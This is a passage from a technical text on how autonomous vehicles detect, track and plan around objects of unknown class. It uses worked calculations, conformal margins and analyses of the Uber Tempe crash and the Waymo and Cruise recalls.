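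Relying on an object's position in the image also helps with unfamiliar objects, because that position does not depend on the object's class. Van Dijk and de Croon found that the networks could estimate the distance to things that never occurred in training. But the networks first have to separate the object from the road, and they did this using cues that some objects lack, such as a dark shadow where the object meets the ground. A pale sofa under an overcast sky, for example, might cast hardly any shadow.

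*Strategies Towards Reliable Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (Gasperini, 2024) identifies moving objects, bad weather and poor light as systematic problems for single-camera depth estimation. It proposes using radar during training to correct the estimated distances of moving objects.

### When estimates drift towards the average

Katie Kang and colleagues reported in 2023 that the outputs of neural networks often drift towards a constant as inputs become stranger. This constant is close to the best prediction a network could make without using the input. For a network trained to minimise squared error, that best prediction is the average of the target values in the training data.

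The explanation is related to the familiarity hypothesis. Suppose a network calculates an object's length from its features h as

length = 4.5 + w · h,

where 4.5 m is the average length of the vehicles in the training data. Familiar vehicles produce strong features that move the answer away from 4.5 m. A strange object produces weak ones, so w · h is small and the answer stays near the average.

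The drift makes the box too large for a sofa 2 m long, so the car leaves more room than necessary or stops where it could have passed. For a tree trunk 10 m long, the box is too short, and if the planner steers the car around the end of the box, the car will hit the rest of the trunk.

The same bias in distance estimates can be harmless or dangerous, depending on the car's speed. Suppose the average distance in training was 25 m, and the estimate for an unfamiliar object lies halfway between the true distance and 25 m. A car brakes when the estimate falls to its stopping distance. At 15 m/s, a car needs 26.25 m to stop, so it brakes when the object is really 27.5 m away, slightly early. At 10 m/s, it needs only 13.3 m, but it doesn't brake until the object is 1.7 m away, and it hits the object before the brakes take effect. The slower car crashes because it starts braking only when the object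 is closer than 25 m, where the estimate is too large.

A designer can choose the constant through the training loss. If the loss penalizes underestimates of size nine times as heavily as overestimates, the best constant is a size that 90% of the training objects do not exceed, rather than the average. Unfamiliar objects then tend to get large boxes, but familiar cars also get boxes that are too large, which makes narrow streets harder to drive through.

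Lidar detectors are less prone to drift in distance. Wong and colleagues' network, for example, locates an object by predicting only the offset of its centre from a fixed grid cell. Drift in that offset might move the box by a metre or two, but not by tens of metres. The network estimates width and length without a fixed reference, so these can still drift without that limit.

### Adding a margin to the box

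If a detector measures unfamiliar objects less accurately, a cautious planner could enlarge every predicted box. Conformal prediction chooses the margin so that a stated share of true boxes falls inside the enlarged ones. It requires no knowledge of how the detector works, only a calibration sample of objects that have known true boxes and were not used in training.

For each object in the sample, the designers calculate how far the true box sticks out of the predicted one on its worst side. They sort these n distances from smallest to largest and take the one at position

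k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

where α is the share of failures they will accept. The detector then moves every side of every new box outwards by that distance. With 999 objects and α = 0.1, k is 900. If the 900th distance is 0.4 m, a predicted box of 2 m by 0.8 m grows to 2.8 m by 1.6 m.

If the new object comes from the same source as the sample, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all the errors are ranked by size. The chance that it is among the 900 smallest is therefore at least 90%, which gives the guarantee. This is true for any network and any distribution of errors, so the guarantee holds even for a bad detector, although its margin has to be wider.

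Like Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee on classification errors, this one holds in full only for objects from the same source as the sample. For others, it weakens by at most the total variation distance D between the old errors and the new ones:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − D

D is 0 when the two kinds of error have the same distribution and 1 when they do not overlap. If D is 0.3, the guaranteed 90% falls to 60%. Nobody can measure D for objects that nobody has collected, and if it could be as high as 0.9, the guarantee falls to 0%.

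In Soum-Fontez and colleagues' results, CenterPoint located unknown objects less accurately than known ones. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, it placed a box within 2 m of 42.4% of known objects and within 0.5 m of 39.0%. For unknown objects, the figures were 11.7% and 7.6%. A position margin of 0.5 m would therefore have been enough for 92% of the known objects it found, but only 65% of the unknown ones. Some of the difference may come from the long buses among the unknown classes, because their centres are hard to place when the laser reaches only one end.

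Checking the overall success rate would not reveal the problem. If 2% of detected objects are unknown, and the margin works for 90% of the known objects and 65% of the unknown ones, it works for 89.5% overall.

Designers can collect unusual objects and use them to calculate a separate, wider margin for boxes that the system flags as unknown. This protects against objects similar to those collected, if the system flags them, but an unknown object that the detector labels "car" still gets the margin for cars. An object without a box gets no margin, and this was the more common failure for CenterPoint.

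## Tracking and predicting an object of unknown class

A bounding box shows where an object is in one frame, but a car that will reach the object two seconds later must predict where it will be by then. The system therefore has to measure the object's motion and assume how that motion will continue. It can measure the motion without knowing the object's class, but most systems base the assumption on the class.

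### From boxes to tracks

For each object, a simple tracker stores a position x and a speed v. When a new frame arrives after a time Δt, it predicts the new position:

x_pred = x + v · Δt

It then looks for a detection near that position and uses the measured position z to correct both values:

x_new = x_pred + α · (z − x_pred)

v_new = v + β · (z − x_pred) / Δt

The constants α and β set how much a new measurement changes the estimated position and speed. Suppose an object is 3.0 m to the side of the car's path and approaching it at 1.0 m/s. A tenth of a second later, the tracker predicts a distance of 2.90 m, but the measured distance is 2.84 m. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the new estimates are 2.87 m and 1.12 m/s towards the path.

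None of this arithmetic uses the object's class. A designer may still require the labels of a track and a detection to match, because this helps to keep a pedestrian apart from the bicycle beside her. But a change of label then starts a new track with no speed estimate. If each measured position is typically off by 0.1 m, two positions a tenth of a second apart give a speed that is typically off by 1.4 m/s, about walking speed. Over half a second, the error falls to about 0.3 m/s. After each restart, the system therefore needs roughly half a second to distinguish a walking person from a standing one.

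### How the class sets the predicted path

A predictor usually chooses a motion model by class. A common model for vehicles rules out many paths by allowing movement only along the direction the vehicle is facing. A pedestrian can step in any direction, so it needs a looser model. Some predictors also assign a goal, such as following the lane.

The wrong class can therefore spoil a prediction even when the position is right. In *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021) give an example in which an advanced predictor handled a car well until the car was labeled "pedestrian". The range of predicted paths then widened sharply, and the self-driving car's own plan changed abruptly.

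In a large set of recordings from the ride-hailing company Lyft, the most likely class changed for 2.1% of tracked objects during observation. The most common changes were between "unknown" and a known class. A majority vote over half a second corrected only 1–3% of the affected objects, because the wrong labels usually lasted longer than that.

Ivanovic and colleagues' predictor receives the probability of every class instead of only the most likely class, and it uses the loose motion model for all objects. They report better forecasts for objects of uncertain class and no loss of accuracy overall. The method is a sensible way to handle confusion between known classes. Its value for unknown objects is less clear, because these made up only 0.1% of the objects in the Tokyo recordings that the team collected to study uncertain labels. Lyft's recordings contain many more unknown objects, but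 the class probabilities there are so close to 0 or 1 that they add little information beyond the most likely class.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was travelling north at about 44 mph (20 m/s) in the right-hand lane, and she was walking east, from the car's left to its right. The table summarizes the record in the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

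| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
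| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round her to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency but holds back braking for 1 s |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually |

The operator took the wheel 0.02 s before the impact, which happened at 39 mph (17 m/s).

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, which mattered because an object's class determined the goal the software assigned to it. It assumed that a vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. Even the correct class would not have been enough, because the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could use their measured velocity to predict that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

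The other failures were in how the system used positions it had already measured. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It also treated anything labelled "other" as static, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way. At 1.5 s it therefore planned to pass a supposedly motionless object on the right, the direction in which the woman was walking.

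A continuous track would probably have been enough to predict the collision. Based on the width of the road and the car's lane, the pedestrian walked about 9 m in the 5.6 s after the first detection, or roughly 1.6 m/s. Continuing in a straight line at that speed would put her in the car's lane when the car arrives.

There was also time to act on such a prediction. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its increase to 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 m to stop. Based on the recorded speeds, it was that far from her about 2.2 s before the impact, 3.4 s after the software had detected her.

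By the time the software detected an emergency, the braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent the collision. Uber had programmed the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the pause, the software was allowed to brake hard only if this would avoid a crash completely, so it did not brake hard to make the crash less severe.

### What else went wrong, and what Uber changed

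The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for five of the last six seconds. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 s to respond and prevent the crash. They also listed several contributing factors. Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators weakly and failed to guard against the inattention that automation encourages. The pedestrian had crossed away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's oversight of testing was insufficient.

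Uber had also cut the crew from two operators to one, and its software switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly to avoid interference between radars. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

Uber's revised software uses an object's earlier positions even after its label changes, and it considers that someone may be crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Uber also removed the one-second pause, allowed hard braking even when it could only make a crash less severe, and let braking build up four times as fast. With the new braking limits alone, braking that began 1.2 s before the original impact would have cut the impact speed from 17 to about 10 m/s. When testing resumed in December 2018, the cars had two operators, Volvo's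 automatic emergency braking switched on, and a top speed of 25 mph.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, describes Uber's replay of the sensor data through the new software. Uber reported that the software classified the woman correctly from 88 m away, predicted her path and braked more than 4 s before the original time of impact. This is good evidence that the combined changes would have prevented the crash. But it doesn't show how well the new software would have predicted her path if it had still failed to classify her, as it would with an unknown object.

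### Tracking without a class

The direct way to preserve an object's history is to match detections by position and motion, and to store the label as a property of the track that can change. The track then keeps its speed estimate when the label goes from "vehicle" to "other" to "bicycle". Without using the label to match detections, the tracker has one less way to tell neighbouring objects apart, so it may swap a pedestrian with the bicycle beside her. It can compare their appearance instead, but according to *COVTrack++* (2026), relying heavily on appearance limits how well two earlier trackers work on new categories. *OVTR* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines motion, appearance and category, and carries category information from frame to frame to make the labels steadier.

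According to the review *Trajectory Prediction in Dynamic Object Tracking* (2025), methods for objects of unknown number and class still rely on accurate initial detection and have trouble with hidden objects, among other weaknesses.

Mohan, Luz and colleagues (2026), in *WayPOP*, built a test for this task by inserting about 670 computer-modelled objects into real driving videos from five cameras, which produced 980 separate tracks. One of their measures is whether a method keeps the same identity for an object over time, regardless of the name it assigns. They report that current methods have serious trouble locating the unknown objects and keeping their identities across frames and cameras.

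That is a poor result, because every inserted object stands still while the car moves past. For the same reason, the benchmark cannot show how well a method measures the speed of a moving unknown object.

### Assuming the worst

Even a perfect track records only past motion. A cautious planner can instead calculate everywhere the object could go. If its top speed is v and it starts at p₀, then after a time t it must be at some position p with

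‖p − p₀‖ ≤ v · t.

This is a circle of radius vt, which the planner enlarges by the object's own size. *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) describes a planner that applies the same principle to nearby vehicles, using a more detailed model of how they move. It combines all the positions they could occupy, adds a margin of 0.28 m, and finds the shortest route outside the resulting area.

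Suppose an object is 3 m to the side of the car's path and the car will reach it in 2 s. The answer depends almost entirely on what the object is:

| Object | Top speed | Farthest it can move in 2 s | Earliest arrival in the car's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post | 0 m/s | 0 m | Never |
| Pedestrian | 2 m/s | 4 m | 1.5 s |
| Deer | 10 m/s | 20 m | 0.3 s |

Worst-case prediction still depends on the object's class, because the class determines the top speed to assume. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023), which applies worst-case prediction to road users hidden from view, uses the highest speed that a road user of a given class can reasonably have. There is no such speed for an object of unknown class. If the planner assumes 10 m/s to be safe, it must allow for any unidentified bin, signpost or planter within 20 m of the path being in front of the car within 2 s, and on most streets the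 car would brake constantly.

A less drastic rule lets the car continue as long as it could still stop if the object moved. Suppose the object needs a time T to reach the path, and the car has a braking delay τ and a deceleration a. At speed u, the car can always either stop in time or get there first if

τ + u/(2a) ≤ T.

With τ = 0.5 s and a = 6 m/s², the pedestrian's 1.5 s allows a speed of up to 12 m/s (43 km/h), counting only collisions with the front of the car. For the deer, T is shorter than the braking delay, so no speed is safe under this rule. People who drive past deer accept a small chance of a collision, which the rule does not allow.

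Measuring the object's current speed relaxes the limit, because an animal that is standing still cannot reach 10 m/s at once. If it accelerates at 5 m/s², it needs about 1.1 s to cover the 3 m, and the car can pass at up to 7 m/s (26 km/h). That is still very slow if the car has to do it for every unidentified object beside a road, and the assumed acceleration again depends on a guess about what the object is.

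Some planners estimate the limits from the object's behaviour. *Robust Predictive Motion Planning by Learning Obstacle Uncertainty* (2024) learns the range of an obstacle's possible control inputs, such as its accelerations, and calculates the reachable positions from that range. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Planning for Autonomous Forced Merging* (2024) uses a similar estimate to shrink the worst-case region around other vehicles, which makes the planner less conservative. This approach suits a vehicle that has been manoeuvring in view for several seconds, but it is riskier with a roadside deer that has not yet moved, because the planner has the same motion data for the deer as it would for a post.

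Worst-case prediction is easiest to justify when few objects need it. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) used it for traffic that might be hidden at junctions, and its planner prevented every collision in three scenarios while making reasonable progress. The planner explicitly puts safety ahead of comfort and traffic flow. If it applied the same priority to every unknown object in a city street, the car would hardly move.

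### Weight, intent and attachment

Even an exact box and a long track leave out things that a planner may need, such as the object's weight. A concrete block 40 cm long and 20 cm high and deep weighs nearly 40 kg, while a plastic bag of the same size weighs a few grams. The box alone does not show which one the car can safely drive over. Movement is a partial clue, since a bag that shifts in the wind must be light, but a bag that lies still could be empty or full of rubble.

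A box also carries no information about intent. Two people may stand 3 m from the car's path, one waiting to cross and the other talking with her back to the road. Their boxes and speeds are the same until one of them moves, and by then a tracker may be too late. If a person steps out when a car at 15 m/s is 30 m away, and the tracker needs half a second to establish her speed, the car is 22.5 m away when it starts to respond, but it needs about 26 m to stop. Posture and gaze could give an earlier warning, but a system can interpret them only after recognising a person.

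Attachment matters because joined objects do not move independently. Two cars linked by a tow rope produce two boxes with what looks like free road between them. Even when a towed vehicle is in plain view, its motion can be predicted wrongly, and one such error led to a recall. On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup truck backwards and at an angle, so the pickup extended from the centre turn lane into the traffic lane beside it. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), a driverless Waymo car approached from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and nobody was hurt. Waymo updated the software and recalled the earlier version, which had run on 444 vehicles.

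Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks, which led the software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly. Waymo did not publish the predicted path, but the motion model for vehicles suggests how such an error can arise. If a pickup moves along its lane at 10 m/s but points 20° away from the lane's direction, a model that assumes it travels the way it points will place it 3.4 m to the side after one second, almost a full lane width. The predicted path would then leave the lane clear. The pickup actually went where the tow truck pulled it, so extending its measured motion would probably have given a better prediction.

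Information about attachment can also mislead a predictor. In March 2023, a driverless Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of a San Francisco bus at about 10 mph. The bus had two sections connected by a flexible joint, and as it pulled out, its rear section hid the front one from the car. Cruise's *Why we do AV recalls* explains that the software predicted that the rear section would follow the path of the front section, which it could no longer observe. It predicted that the bus would keep moving, but the bus had begun to slow down, as Cruise told the regulator. The car braked too late. Cruise updated the software on all the affected vehicles within two days of the collision, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*.

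## Designs that combine rejection with estimation, and how to choose

A planner can use an object's measured position even when the system has declined to classify the object. Wong and colleagues' detector makes this possible by outlining objects it labels "unknown", but it doesn't specify what the car should do with the outline. Later designs address this in different ways, from a separate obstacle check that never uses an object's class to a system that requests a better classification only when it could change the car's path.

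### Perception Simplex

Bansal and colleagues built their lidar algorithm into a design called Perception Simplex, which runs two systems side by side. The mission layer is an ordinary driving system that uses neural networks to recognise objects. In their tests, it was Baidu's open-source Apollo 5.0. The safety layer finds obstacles by geometry alone and checks whether the mission layer has missed any. A survey of four fatal crashes with public investigation reports motivated the design. One was the Tempe crash, and in the other three the automated system failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in the vehicle's path.

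Their argument for leaving out the class is short. Let O_1 to O_M be the areas of road that M obstacles occupy. A path is safe if it stays out of every one of these areas, which is the same as staying out of their union:

O = O_1 ∪ O_2 ∪ … ∪ O_M

The planner must therefore distinguish occupied ground from free ground, but it doesn't have to identify what is there. A sofa next to a skip blocks the same ground whether the software counts them as one object or two. The safety layer keeps only the shortest distance to each obstacle and the line the car must not cross.

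The argument assumes that the car must avoid every obstacle, so it offers no way to decide that a plastic bag is safe to drive over. Bansal and colleagues claim only that the car can avoid a collision without knowing an object's class, and they agree that the class helps with predicting movement and planning manoeuvres.

For each obstacle it finds, the safety layer checks whether the mission layer has reported something that covers the obstacle at about the right distance. If so, it does nothing. Otherwise, it calculates everywhere the obstacle could be before the car can stop, using its position, its velocity and an assumed maximum acceleration. If that region overlaps the car's planned path, the safety layer brakes. It also limits the car's speed to

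v = √(a²L² + 2aD) − aL,

where a is the deceleration, L the delay before braking and D the distance within which the car must be able to stop. In a simulation with a = 7.5 m/s² and L = 0.01 s, the limit was 17.7 m/s (64 km/h), which implies a D of about 21 m. The simulated lidar had a range of 100 m, but its beams were too sparse to guarantee detection of an object 0.75 m tall much beyond 21 m. The assumed delay is also very short. With the half-second delay of the earlier braking examples, the limit falls to about 14 m/s.

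The team tested the design in 2,400 simulated runs, with a vehicle 10 to 100 m ahead and starting speeds of 5 to 40 m/s. In a third of the runs, they deleted the vehicle from the mission layer's output. At starting speeds below the limit, the car did as well as one that braked from the first instant, which is the best that braking can achieve. Above the limit, it crashed more often than with immediate braking. These results are good evidence that the override works once the lidar algorithm has found an obstacle. However, the obstacle was always an ordinary vehicle, so the runs did not test unfamiliar shapes or materials. The team also does not report how often the car stopped needlessly. In one run with a vehicle in the next lane, the safety layer added some braking but hardly changed the car's speed.

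A wrong label can still cause a crash in this design. If the mission layer detects a concrete block, labels it a plastic bag and drives over it, the safety layer does not intervene, because the block is on the mission layer's list. Bansal and colleagues describe a similar case in which the safety layer releases the brakes once the mission layer has detected a deer. It does so even if the car then hits the deer, because avoiding it could cause a worse collision with another vehicle. In Tempe, the software had detected the woman 5.6 s before the impact, so a check for missed objects would probably not have helped her.

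### Judging an object by the harm it could do

An image can be unfamiliar without being dangerous. McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, give the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings and then enters one with black ceilings. A score based on how unfamiliar each image is may flag every image, although the ceiling doesn't affect whether the robot hits a wall. They therefore measure how uncertain the robot is about a collision instead of how unfamiliar the image is.

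Their method compresses the camera image into a short list of numbers, each with a range of plausible values. It draws several samples from those ranges and turns each sample into an image that resembles the training data. One or more networks then predict, for each image, how soon the robot will hit something if it follows a given series of steering commands. The robot asks a person for help when

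μ − β · σ < 2 seconds,

where μ is the average predicted time, σ is its standard deviation and β sets the level of caution. Suppose the sampled images differ only in the colour of the floor and all give 5 s. Then σ is 0 and the robot continues. If an unfamiliar obstacle leads to predictions of 1, 3, 5 and 7 s, the average is 4 s and σ is about 2.2 s. With β = 1 the result is 1.8 s, so the robot asks for help.

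The team tested the method on recordings from a radio-controlled car in a building that was not in the training data. The table shows the share of crashes prevented when the car drove itself 50%, 80% or 90% of the time. The test assumed that a person asked for help always prevented the crash.

| Basis for asking for help | 50% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangeness of the image | 23.6% | 8.8% | 7.6% |
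| One network that predicts collisions | 85.3% | 64.9% | 50.7% |
| Several such networks | 89.6% | 75.3% | 65.2% |
| Several networks and resampled images | 91.4% | 76.6% | 64.0% |

The strangeness score was almost useless here. Asking for help at random 20% of the time would be expected to avert roughly 20% of crashes, more than twice as many as the score did. Predicting collisions accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and using several networks helped further. The resampling that gives the method its name raised the result by about one percentage point at 80% and lowered it by about one at 90%.

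Resampling might also hide new objects. The method can produce only images that resemble its training data, so it might replace an unfamiliar obstacle with empty floor in every sample, and the networks would then all predict a clear path. This did not happen in McAllister and colleagues' simulated example, where uncertainty rose when traffic cones absent from training came into view, but they do not rule it out elsewhere.

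Taha and colleagues built a harm detector that takes as input a camera image, a laser scan, and the car's speed and steering angle. It has to learn the boundaries of the danger zone ahead of the car from labelled examples. In one case, it classified an object as harmful at 6.6 m/s and harmless at 1.4 m/s, although the object was closer at the lower speed.

They tested it in simulation on scenes that included 11 kinds of object absent from training, such as barrels, hay bales and mailboxes. Average precision was 0.81 on scenes with only familiar objects and 0.72 on the mixed scenes. For the unfamiliar objects alone it was 0.50 (0.65 for harmful ones and 0.34 for harmless ones). This measure is harsh because it counts every box drawn around nothing as an error on an unfamiliar object. Without those boxes, average precision on unfamiliar objects is 0.72. The most common confusion was calling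 an object harmful one or two frames too early, which would usually have little effect on the car.

These results are encouraging, but the harm label itself probably contributes little, because software can compare a detected box with the danger zone by simple arithmetic. The benefit may come instead from labelling street furniture and other static objects as well as vehicles and pedestrians, so that the network does not learn to treat the static objects as background. Taha and colleagues report no comparison with a detector trained on the same objects without the harm labels.

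The zone is also too short at high speed, because its depth grows in proportion to speed while braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), a car with a half-second delay and braking of 6 m/s² needs about 65 m to stop. At that speed, the zone is 50 m deep plus a fixed minimum distance. Unless that minimum is more than 10 m, an object 60 m ahead counts as harmless even though the car can't stop before reaching it.

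A deer standing beside the road is outside the zone too. In *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories*, Mori, Storms and Peters (2023) define relevance more broadly, counting any object that can change the set of trajectories open to the car. They assume the worst about how the object will move, so the deer is relevant even while it stands still. They developed the definition to test perception software on motorway recordings, but it also suggests which rejected objects a planner can safely ignore.

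### Asking a larger model for the name

*Not All Uncertainty Matters* presents SIGMA, a driving design that estimates whether better information would change the car's path before requesting it. A small detector in the car marks any box whose confidence is below 0.8 as a possible unknown object. A three-dimensional detector estimates the uncertainty in each object's position and size, and the planner enlarges uncertain obstacles accordingly. A larger model on a remote server can recognise more kinds of object but takes longer to respond.

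To decide whether to contact the server, SIGMA first plans a path around the enlarged obstacles. The cost of that path, J_base, rises with departures from the intended route and with abrupt control. SIGMA then samples plausible positions for the obstacles, plans a path for each sample at a cost J, and calculates

expected gain = average of (J_base − J) / J_base.

If J_base is 10 and four samples have costs of 10, 10, 6 and 6, the expected gain is 20%. If all four cost 10, the gain is zero. The car contacts the server only if the gain outweighs the cost of the request and the answer is expected to arrive in time. The server then recommends keeping the lane or moving left or right. The car's planner still checks for collisions and uses its own route if the answer is late or unusable.

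The formula varies only the objects' locations, not their identities, even though the server's main contribution is a better name. If a bag and a concrete block would occupy the same space, learning which one is there adds no value under the formula.

On the images used to choose the threshold, the detector kept 83% of known objects as known and marked 71% of unknown objects as unknown. On test images with six different unknown classes, the figures were 89% and 61%. The test figures are the better guide, because designers cannot tune a threshold on objects they have not foreseen. At those rates, about 39% of unknown objects with a box keep a known name, and 11% of known objects are wrongly marked as unknown. A car with ten known objects in view would therefore wrongly mark about one per frame, so it needs the gain calculation to avoid contacting the server constantly.

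The team compared SIGMA with a car that had no server and one that contacted the server every five seconds. On a simulated route of about 110 m with four unknown objects, SIGMA took 22.4 s on average, against 25.9 s without a server and 24.1 s with regular requests. In the run the team describes in detail, SIGMA made two requests instead of four. At a simulated crossroads, the car without a server failed every time because it treated a doghouse and a moving pickup truck as uncertain obstacles, and the space it left around them blocked every path. A car that measures objects without identifying them can therefore get stuck if it leaves wide margins around too many of them.

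The main route tests used target speeds of only 3 and 6 m/s. At 6 m/s, the car has several seconds to consult a server about an object 30 m away. At 15 m/s, it has a quarter of a second to decide, which is very little time to contact a server and run a large model.

### A worked choice

Suppose the car has measured an object in its lane but rejected its name. The designers estimate a 0.3 chance that the object is solid, and they set the cost of hitting a solid object at 100 and of driving over a soft one at 0. Driving on then has an expected cost of 0.3 × 100 = 30. Stopping costs 4, mainly because of the traffic behind. The car could also slow down and steer round the object, which has an expected cost of

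1 + 30p,

where the 1 covers the delay and p is the chance that the estimated edge of the object is wrong by more than the clearance. Steering round is cheaper than stopping only if 1 + 30p is less than 4, so p must be below 0.1. Chow's rule compares answering with rejecting, but a measured edge gives the car this third option.

The value of p could depend heavily on whether the object is familiar. In Soum-Fontez and colleagues' lidar results, a 0.5 m margin was too small for 8% of the known objects detected and 35% of the unknown ones. Using these as rough values of p gives steering costs of 3.4 and 11.5, so the car should steer round the known object and stop for the unknown one. Only errors towards the car's path would cause a collision, but even if that halves p for unknown objects, to about 0.18, stopping still has the lower cost. Measuring the object's edge directly from laser points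 might make p much lower.

The best action also depends on where the car is. If the penalty for stopping is 15 on a busy motorway, steering round the object is better whenever p is below about 0.47. In an empty car park, where the penalty for stopping is 0.5, the car should always stop.

A name is more worth waiting for when the measurements are poor. Suppose, using the same numbers, that a larger model could determine with certainty whether the object is solid, in time for the car to respond. This would reduce the expected cost from 1.6 to 0.9 with p = 0.02, and from 4 to 1.2 with p = 0.2.

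### Scans, grasps and drones

The choice in this example depends on which property of the object the action needs, how wrong the estimate of that property can be for an unfamiliar object, and what drawbacks the fallback has. Conformal prediction does not reliably bound the estimation error, because its guarantee weakens for unfamiliar objects. The table applies these considerations to other machines.

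| Use | What the action needs | Error on unfamiliar input | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car avoiding an object | Distance and edges | Limited for most solid surfaces in clear air | Stopping, which can be dangerous in traffic |
| Medical scan | Diagnosis or urgency | No general limit | A specialist reads the scan |
| Robot grasp | Shape, grip and weight | Shape is often measurable, weight is not | Leave the object alone |
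| Drone avoiding an object | Distance and free space | Limited for large surfaces, poor for thin wires | Hover or land |

Rejection suits medical scans. A doctor usually needs to know what a spot on a lung is, because a harmless scar and a tumour can be the same size. The measurements may also fail. In 2018, Jeffrey De Fauw and colleagues described a system that outlines the tissues in a retinal scan and then recommends how urgently the patient needs treatment. On scans from a second type of scanner, nearly half of its recommendations were wrong until the team retrained the outlining network, which cut the error rate to about 3%. Although this was a covariate shift rather than a new disease, it shows that outlining can depend on familiar input as much as naming does. Passing the scan to a specialist usually causes only a delay, but it can do much more harm in a clinic that has no specialist.

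A robot arm can often pick up an object without naming it. In 2017, Jeffrey Mahler and colleagues described a network that uses a depth image to estimate the chance that a particular grip will hold. They tested it on 40 household objects absent from its training data. Of the 69 grips it rated as reliable, 68 succeeded. The design combines estimation with rejection, since the robot can decline any grip with a low estimate. Declining also has little downside, as Sinha and colleagues noted. The name matters when the object is fragile, hot or sharp, none of which a depth image shows reliably.

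A drone in flight also needs to know the shape and position of objects more than their names. Antonio Loquercio and colleagues reported in 2021 that a drone trained only in simulation could use depth images to fly fast through forests and a collapsed building, where it had never trained. It did not have to identify a tree to avoid it. Choosing a safe fallback is harder, because a drone can hover only for a while before it has to land. To land safely, it needs to recognise the ground below, since a flat road has nearly the same shape as a flat field.

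### When both channels fail, or disagree

A second channel is much less useful if it fails for the same reasons as the first. Suppose a detector misses 1% of obstacles and a separate geometric check also misses 1%. If the failures are independent, both miss one obstacle in 10,000. If 10% of the detector's misses have a cause that also defeats the check, such as fog, both miss about one obstacle in 900.

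Bansal and colleagues also note that copies of the same software share its faults. Their safety layer uses a different algorithm from the mission layer, so it can catch an object that a neural network misses because of its training. But the safety layer and Apollo, the mission layer, both rely on lidar, so a black, mirrored or transparent surface could defeat both. Fog is easier to allow for because the speed limit falls as the lidar's range shrinks, provided that the car can determine that range. The team leaves combining several kinds of sensor in the safety layer to future work.

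The channels can also disagree when only one of them is wrong. Suppose each misses 1% of obstacles and raises a false alarm in 1% of clear scenes, independently of the other. A car that brakes when either channel reports an obstacle misses 0.01% of obstacles but brakes needlessly in about 2% of clear scenes. A car that brakes only when both report one misses about 2% of obstacles but brakes needlessly in 0.01% of clear scenes. Perception Simplex is close to the first rule, since its safety layer can brake when the mission layer has found nothing. SMIRK uses the second, because needless emergency braking was the greater danger for a car with an attentive driver. The choice of rule therefore also depends on how much harm the fallback can do.

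A planner can also receive the confidence of each detection instead of a decision to accept or reject it. Bühler, Gaidon and colleagues tested this in *Driving Through Ghosts* (2020) by adding false objects to a simulated car's detections. When the car treated every detection as real, the false objects cut its average speed from 4.2 to 3.2 m/s. Discarding low-confidence detections raised the speed to 4.0 m/s, but the car then collided in 5% of runs, compared with none before. With a planner trained to use each detection's confidence, the car averaged 4.2 m/s and also collided in 5% of runs.

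The gain over discarding doubtful detections was therefore small, and both methods were less safe than treating every detection as real. Bühler and colleagues also assumed that false objects tend to have lower confidence than real ones, and they excluded completely unfamiliar inputs, where confidence may no longer be related to error. Such a planner could treat a real sofa detected with low confidence as a false object.
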